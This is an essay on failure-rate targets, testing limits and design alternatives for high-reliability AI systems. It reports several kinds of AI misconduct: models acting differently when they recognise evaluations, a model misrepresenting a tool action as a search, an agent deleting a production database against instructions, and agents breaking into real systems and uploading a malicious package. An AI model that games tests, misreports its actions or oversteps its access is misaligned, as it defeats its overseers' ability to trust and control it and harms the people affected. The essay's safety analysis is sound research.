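# When extreme reliability requirements should change what kind of AI system gets built

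## Catastrophic failure rates and the kinds of AI system compared

Some AI systems make mistakes that take only an afternoon to fix. If a coding agent, which writes and edits software with little supervision, introduces a bug, a test fails, the programmer reverts the change, and the agent tries again. But if a controller that moves an airliner's flight surfaces gives one wrong command near the ground, it can kill several hundred people, with no chance to try again. An error rate that would be excellent for a coding agent would therefore be unacceptable for a flight controller.

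Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have long set numerical limits on how often catastrophic failures may occur. When such a limit allows an AI system almost no disasters, its developer can either try to make a general-purpose agent reliable enough or build a more restricted system with fewer ways to cause one. The choice depends first on how low the failure rate must be.

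Whether a system can fail catastrophically depends more on the actions it can take than on its label. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions not to. A business can reverse such a mistake only if someone kept a backup.

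### Catastrophe, failure rate and exposure

A catastrophic failure causes very large, irreversible harm. An agent that books the wrong hotel has failed at its task, but not catastrophically. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that did catastrophic harm in one run out of a hundred could still average very well.

A catastrophic failure rate means little without a stated threshold for "very large," and different fields set that threshold very differently. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance that aircraft makers can follow when seeking US certification, classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for weapons and military equipment better known as MIL-STD-882E,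 sets the threshold at one death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million. The financial criterion is looser than the sense of "catastrophic" used here, because money can be repaid. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues have in mind tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

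The failure rate is the probability of failure per hour of operation or per use, and the unit is part of the number. Exposure is the number of hours or uses over which a system can fail. (The FAA has a narrower term, "exposure time", for the interval between two moments at which a part is known to work.) Rate times exposure gives the expected number of failures, so anyone who can say how many catastrophes are tolerable can work backwards to a rate:

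tolerated rate per use = catastrophes tolerated ÷ (uses per year × years)

If a service is used 10⁸ times a year, about 270,000 times a day, and society will accept one catastrophe from it per 10,000 years, the tolerated rate is 1 ÷ (10⁸ × 10⁴), or 10⁻¹² per use. For a system used only 100 times a year, the same tolerance allows a rate of 10⁻⁶ per use, which is a million times higher. One catastrophe per 10,000 years is not an extravagant demand, since a society that ran a hundred such services would still expect a catastrophe every century.

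The result is an average, so it doesn't show how failures cluster over time. If every copy of a model shares one fault, years without incident may be followed by many failures in a single week.

A system's catastrophic failure rate is its overall failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that are catastrophic. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses can still meet a limit of 10⁻¹² catastrophic failures per use if no more than one in a billion of its failures is catastrophic. Training an agent to make fewer mistakes mainly lowers the overall failure rate, while restricting what a mistake can do lowers the share that are catastrophic.

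### Industry targets and their units

The best-known figure comes from aviation, where the FAA looks for an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition is one specific problem with the aircraft, such as losing all pitch control, so the figure does not cover the aircraft as a whole.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶, and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions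 and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

Two of those inputs are guesses, and the FAA does not rely on the calculation alone. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This rule guards against common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. A calculated result of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

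Industrial plants follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety functions, such as the one that shuts a valve when pressure climbs too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SIL), and SIL 4 is the strictest. According to the British safety regulator HSE, engineers rate a function that acts no more than once a year by its probability of failure on demand, and one that acts more often, or continuously, by its failure rate per hour. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs describes the per-demand limit for SIL 4 as one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands.

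| Level | Rare use: dangerous failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns agree only at about one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁴ per yearly demand is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. For a service with 10⁸ uses a year, the same per-demand figure would permit 10,000 dangerous failures annually. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, with no unit. If that were per hour, it would describe SIL 1.

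Buhl and colleagues offer an illustrative threshold for AI, under which risk is unacceptable if a system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. At 10⁸ uses a year, this is 10⁻¹⁵ per use, a thousand times stricter than the example above. The threshold is part of a sketch, which they do not claim would be adequate for a real system. They expect early practice to rely on qualitative aims or on limits to what a model can do.

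Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the record of similar pumps. The Department of Defense holds that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. It therefore grades software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has over the hardware. Failure rates this low are also very hard to verify by testing, the obvious substitute for a historical record.

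### Removing a hazard before guarding against it

Safety engineers have long preferred to eliminate a hazard if possible and add protection only against what remains. The Department of Defense sets this out as an order of precedence. The first choice is a design or material in which the hazard does not exist. If that is not possible, engineers alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. Next come engineered devices that interrupt an accident under way, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The Department advises against relying on that last group alone for catastrophic hazards, and a programme may not record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings.

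The chemical industry calls this idea inherently safer design. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, gives its principle as "what you don't have, can't leak". His cases include the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England. Plants of that type converted little of their raw material on each pass, so large quantities of hot, flammable liquid circulated under pressure. At Bhopal in India ten years later, the toxic chemical that escaped was an intermediate product that was convenient but not essential to store. After the disaster, many companies drastically cut their stocks of it.

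Protections against fire range from active to passive to inherently safer. A water spray is active because someone or something must turn it on, and its valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive because it doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Building with a material that does not burn is inherently safer.

Kletz calls his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Dennis Hendershot of the Center for Chemical Process Safety gives two reasons for modesty in the trade magazine CEP (2012). First, a change that reduces one hazard may increase another, so a process is inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard. Second, the dangerous property is sometimes also the useful one, as with petrol, which must burn to work as a fuel.

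Both points carry over to AI. The nearest equivalent of a tank of flammable liquid is the set of harmful actions a system can take before anyone intervenes. A developer can shrink that set by leaving out abilities or access, or can keep it as it is and add monitors, alarms and instructions. But much of an agent's usefulness comes from its freedom to act, so taking that freedom away means giving up useful work, or spending extra money and time, to get a safer design.

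### A general agent and four alternatives

A general agent pursues goals across many kinds of task by choosing and carrying out its own actions. Suppose someone gives one access to their email and bank accounts and asks it to keep the bills paid. It finds the invoices, queries one that looks wrong, moves money from savings and pays. It does this without a list of steps, and it can respond to situations that nobody foresaw.

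A narrow tool does one kind of task, and a person or a fixed program decides how to use its output. For the same household, it might read an invoice and return the payee, the amount and the due date, leaving the householder to pay. The tool may still contain a large neural network, because "narrow" describes only the range of its work.

The non-agentic predictor can have knowledge as broad as the agent's. Its developers train it to estimate what is true, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. When the householder asks how likely the account is to run out of money if the rent is paid on Friday, the predictor gives a probability. Its training did not reward it for influencing whether the householder then delays the rent.

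Another approach puts mathematically proved parts around or inside a system. It begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification is a proof, checked by computer, that the system meets the specification in every case the specification covers. In the household, a payment module could be proved never to send more than £500 in a day or pay anyone outside an approved list, whatever an AI model proposes. Designers can also add a fallback controller, which is simple and trusted and takes over when the more capable controller is about to leave the safe region. In the household, this might be a fixed set of standing orders. More ambitious proposals extend the proof to the system's effects on its surroundings, which requires a mathematical description of those effects, called a world model.

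A scaffold is ordinary program code that divides a task, calls AI models on the parts and controls how their outputs are used. In a scaffold that pays invoices, for example, one call reads the invoice, a second compares it with the contract, and a third checks the payee against last month's. The models have no access to the bank account, and the code releases the payment only if all three outputs agree.

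These categories overlap. A scaffold can call narrow tools and pass the result to a verified payment module. General agents also run inside some ordinary code, so the difference between an agent and a scaffold is one of degree. A workable test is whether the model selects the next action. If it does, the system is behaving as an agent, however much code surrounds it.

### Safety cases

Whichever system a developer builds, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Several industries base that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases first formally appeared in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

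Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system and the conditions of use. The objective defines "safe enough", perhaps as one of the rates above or as a comparison, such as a self-driving car being at least as safe as a human driver. The evidence is what the developer has observed or proved, and the argument explains why it shows that the system meets the objective. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

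A developer could argue that an AI system is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm, because outside controls would stop it, because it could do harm but reliably does not, or because other AI systems have assessed it as safe. The first argument is the easiest to support with existing methods, but it fails once a system becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

Critics complain that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues argue that too many AI safety cases start from a finished system and reason that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. On this view, a developer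 has to begin the safety case before choosing between an agent and its alternatives, while the design is still easy to change.

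## How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate

The simplest evidence that a system rarely fails is a long run without a failure. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT reaches about 3. A tester who sees no failures in T hours can therefore reject any rate above 3/T with 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing.

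95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ T

Demonstrating the FAA's figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would therefore take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of running a single copy. The same rule applies to failure rates measured per use or per mile.

| Claimed rate | Failure-free exposure needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per use | 3 million uses | 30,000 years at 100 uses a year; 3 days at a million test runs a day |
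| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years with one copy; 34 years with 10,000 copies |
| 10⁻¹² per use | 3 trillion uses | 30,000 years at 10⁸ uses a year; 8 years at a billion uses a day |

These are best cases. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/T. The rule also holds only if the test resembles real use and the testers notice every failure.

### More copies, faster tests and repairs

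Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot easily shorten these times. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system allowed one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. One copy would take about 1.14 million years to show its first failure. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten. Developers also cannot simply multiply together the small failure rates of several redundant programs, because verifying that the programs fail independently, to the required level, takes just as long.

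Faster testing helps more, but only with systems that rarely act. It doesn't help with a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, because the computer already runs at full speed. If a program makes one decision a month and a tester can check each decision in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's requirement takes 16 days.

Some AI systems would be of this slow kind, such as an adviser that officials consult a hundred times a year. But someone or something must judge millions of test outputs, and the count is worthless if that judge overlooks failures. Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that simulated tests could now be very long. By then, the main doubt was whether the test equipment and the method for telling right outputs from wrong ones could be trusted.

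Developers also repair the faults that testing reveals, but the gains in reliability shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined the test record of a military-style command and control program. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability little. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so the repaired version must run for a long time again before testing can provide confidence in it.

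Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result uses Bayesian statistics, which start from what an assessor believed before the test and update it with the outcome. They described the assessor's belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After T failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

((b + T) ÷ (b + T + t))^a

For an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a is 1 and b is 0, so the chance that a system survives another t hours after T hours without failure is T ÷ (T + t). This is one half when t equals T. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving a thousand more, and about one chance in a million of surviving a billion more.

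The number b is roughly the number of failure-free hours that the assessor credits to the system before the test begins. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more without failure must credit almost a million hours in advance. A developer's record is weak evidence for crediting so many hours. If n earlier projects all succeeded and the assessor has no other evidence, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target, even assuming that it resembles the earlier ones.

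### What a strong prior adds

Design evidence can supply a better starting point, but turning it into a full probability distribution risks wishful thinking. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90% sure that a failure rate lies below some value, but none for saying how that 90% is distributed across the lower values. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

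Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Their benchmark was the American human driver of 2013, with 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Suppose a manufacturer designs a car to be a hundred times safer, and an assessor has confidence θ, before any road test, that it has met this goal. In the least favourable case, the car either only just meets the goal, ε, or is only just worse than the rate the manufacturer wants to claim, p. The odds in the car's favour start at θ to 1 − θ, and every failure-free mile improves them slightly. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the distance needed is:

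failure-free miles ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

By the classical calculation, the car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. RAND published this figure in a widely cited study, and it comes from applying the 3/T rule to miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is that safe needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as the classical figure.

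The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes entirely from the 90%, and the manufacturer has to justify that figure before the car reaches the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest doing so with relatively simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Because these subsystems need not use machine learning, engineers can verify them by conventional means. The 90% would then rest on the historical share of similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults, rather than on opinion alone.

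If the assessor's prior knowledge concerns only the goal ε, the method cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however many miles are driven. A failure also greatly increases the mileage required. For a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatal events per mile, the formula requires about 190 million failure-free miles at 90% prior confidence. After one fatality, Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion miles.

All of this assumes that test runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that assumption, perhaps because a car may make several mistakes in a row in bad weather. It found that if the assessor's confidence before the test is too low, a growing record of success eventually makes the assessor less confident that the system is reliable enough. A long run without failures may only mean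 that failures come in clusters and no cluster has occurred yet.

### Why a test hour is worth less for AI

A system's failure rate depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) extends the point to individual users, who face different probabilities of failure from the same model because their patterns of requests differ.

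The effect can be large because a model's errors tend to concentrate on a few inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, 2026) gave three small language models many thousands of variants of school mathematics problems. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of one model's errors came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. The average error rate would greatly understate how often the model fails for someone whose work often involves that fraction.

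Updates make old evidence less relevant. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many further miles a new version of a car needs after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs none. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version originally needed. The new version can need more because the assessor's strong confidence in the design goal applied only to the old version, and the new assessment starts from just an uncertain comparison between the two.

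Language models change quickly by this standard. OpenAI's users went from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). A developer can also change a model's instructions or tools without changing its name.

Adversaries pose a different problem because they do not choose inputs at random. The average failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to the worst request a determined person can find. An attacker may also succeed through persistence alone. If a harmful request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, someone who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the 3/T rule.

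The last difficulty does not arise with pumps or flight computers. AI models can generally recognise safety evaluations as tests, according to OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They often behave differently when they do, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

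Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the remaining tests can reveal a failure, so the failure-rate limit that testing can demonstrate rises from 3/T to 3 ÷ ((1 − r) × T). A model that recognises 90% of its tests therefore needs ten times as much testing to demonstrate the same limit. If it recognises all of them, a safe model and a dangerous one produce identical records, however many tests are run. An assessor who began with a 1% suspicion that the model was dangerous must still have a suspicion of at least 1% afterwards. Even if a dangerous model would cause a catastrophe only once in a million real uses, that 1% alone adds 10⁻⁸ per use to the expected failure rate, which is 10,000 times the required limit of 10⁻¹².

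Williams and colleagues try to make tests more realistic by replaying actual conversations. They take the opening of a user's conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. Before GPT-5.1 was released, this method would have caught its habit of using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI's estimates of how often unwanted behaviours would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and in the worst cases by a factor of about 10.

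An error of that size is tolerable for common behaviours. For very rare ones, the obstacle is having too few conversations. OpenAI analysed roughly 1.3 million. Even if it had replayed them all with a single model and found no instance of a behaviour, the 3/T rule would put the upper limit on that behaviour's rate at about 2.3 per million conversations.

### Exposure from large fleets

Popular AI services accumulate operating experience faster than any aircraft maker can. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, three days without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per query. Operating records have established very high reliability before. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year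 until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

For errors that a developer can reverse, this is a strong argument. Users report a fault, engineers correct it, and the service improves.

Gathering evidence from deployed systems works badly for a harm that must not happen even once, because collecting the evidence means running the risk. Demonstrating a rate λ takes 3/λ uses, and a system that fails at exactly that rate will fail three times on average in that many uses. A gradual release reduces the problem less than one might expect. If a developer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and each stage doubles the total exposure so far, Littlewood and Strigini's result gives each stage a 50% chance of a first failure when no earlier stage has had one.

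Fleets can still help indirectly by revealing failures too small to be catastrophic. If a payment agent sends money to the wrong person once in a million uses, a large service will measure that rate within days. But the share of those errors that are catastrophic has to be established another way, such as by a hard limit on how much money the agent can move.

### Forecasts from small samples

Jones and colleagues offer a way to anticipate rare behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply on one attempt in many thousands. Jones and colleagues therefore assigned each query a probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even when the sampled answer was harmless. The highest of these probabilities may be tiny among a hundred queries but will probably be higher among a hundred thousand, and they found that it grows in a regular way. They converted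 each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one was. They then fitted a straight line through these points and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000. Of the misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. Across the experiments, the forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the sample contained. But the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

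Later methods make rare failures easier to sample:

- Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10% takes ten million ordinary runs. Their method learns which inputs cause trouble, samples those more heavily and corrects for the imbalance afterwards. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs.
- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deliberately alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then calculates how likely they were in the original. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ for a given query.
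- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, climb towards a severe behaviour in steps. They find the worst tenth of cases, say, then search near those for the worst tenth again. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. Their prompts are artificial, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

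These methods are valuable for finding faults and comparing models, but their savings are small compared with what the strictest targets require. A 156-fold reduction would still leave about 19 billion of three trillion test runs. The methods also need failures, or milder versions of them, to learn from, and Kim and colleagues had to leave out combinations of model and problem that produced too few errors.

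A catastrophe may come without such warning. These experiments measured behaviours that are easy to score, such as an overlong answer or a forbidden keyword. An agent might do irreversible harm through a long series of individually ordinary actions, and testers can only stage that in a simulation, which the agent may recognise. Checking that the straight line continues as far as 10⁻¹² would also require collecting the data that the forecast was meant to replace. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to the reliability models of their day, arguing that experiments at moderate failure rates could disprove such a model but never prove that it holds at extremely low ones.

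### When the design has to supply the evidence

Aviation has faced this problem for decades. The industry's software standard, DO-178, set no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters found no trustworthy way to estimate them. It specified good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice does not guarantee an extremely low failure rate, and that its effect on the rate was largely unmeasured. The British aviation authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls, even though it could not fully verify the software, as its head of avionics, Brian Perry, conceded in remarks quoted in *Design for Validation*. Defenders of the standard could say that requiring proof by testing would have grounded useful aircraft.

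Butler and Finelli considered relaxing the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or no longer trying to show by experiment that software meets it, but they liked neither option. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time took this approach. It never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safeguards.

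The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the tests it allows and what engineers already know about similar systems. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that later writers attributed to them. A developer can work out the limit for a particular system by dividing three by the number of realistic, failure-free uses they can collect without risking the catastrophe itself. If the tolerated rate is lower than that limit, part of the safety argument has to be based on how the system is built.

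## How reliable general agents are, and the case for improving them

General agents still fail at ordinary tasks so often that a few hundred runs are enough to study their failures. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied these failures using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers care about more than the average success rate. They split reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics.

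| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
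| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance; severity of harm |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, reflects both properties.

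The metrics aim to separate reliability from raw accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that completes the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1 for consistency, while an agent that completes every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but the first agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

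Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail with a probability of one in five.

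Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when repeating it under identical conditions. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a user reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

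The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, which is at most 1. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, those violations would lower it by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate constraint.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to err would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks. A more serious objection to their study is its small size. It used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. By the 3/T rule, even 130 runs without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of about 2%. The study also predates newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is good evidence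 that agents were inconsistent in mid-2026, but a study of this size could not have shown that an agent was fit for dangerous work.

### How errors accumulate over long tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake it cannot recover from. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert, not the agent, needs to complete it. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

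The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate, so that each further minute of a task carries the same risk. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

(1/2)^(t ÷ h)

The agent then completes a task of length 2h a quarter of the time, and one of length 4h one time in 16. For a 99% chance of success, the task can be no longer than h × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5), or about h/69.

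Gus Hamilton reanalysed the same data with a model in which the failure rate can fall as the task goes on:

(1/2)^((t ÷ h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans, with wide margins of error. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right.

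The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements of public models that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The table below shows what each model would imply if a working week is taken as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

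| Required chance of success | Longest task, constant rate | Longest task, falling rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.99% | 21 seconds | half a second |
| 99.9999% | 0.2 seconds | less than a thousandth of a second |

The two models fit the existing data about equally well, because they differ most at the extremes, where there are few measurements. A falling failure rate predicts more success on very long tasks, with a 16% chance at 160 hours against 6% for a constant rate. But it also predicts that the tasks an agent can do with high reliability are shorter, because with the same 50% horizon more of the failures must come early.

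Published figures for an older model tend to support the falling rate. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. A constant rate would predict an 80% horizon of 44 minutes from the 50% horizon, and κ = 0.7 would predict 27 minutes. However, METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the comparison partly reflects the shape of that curve.

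A failure rate that falls during a task does not necessarily mean that the agent is learning as it works. If some tasks are hopeless for it from the start, its failures will cluster early even if it learns nothing. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task and taking a vote can help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always failed. On the tasks where it always succeeded, GPT-5 may be far more reliable than the table suggests, but METR's usual six runs per task are too few to establish this, since six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

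METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the systems than shorter ones. The 99% figures in the table fall in or near this range, where a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty.

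The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work appears to be harder for agents than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own use of agents. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from how Naam made the estimates, because he converted a general index of AI capability to METR's scale. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible.

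In OpenAI's own results, agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), summarised in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. METR's newest tests showed a similar weakness on tasks where success is hard to check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

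All these numbers concern task failure, which is rarely catastrophic. A horizon doesn't show what share of an agent's failures are catastrophic, and a harmful action counts as a success if it completes the task.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several agents did harm while doing what their testers had asked. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the behaviour misaligned, finding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their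 tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.
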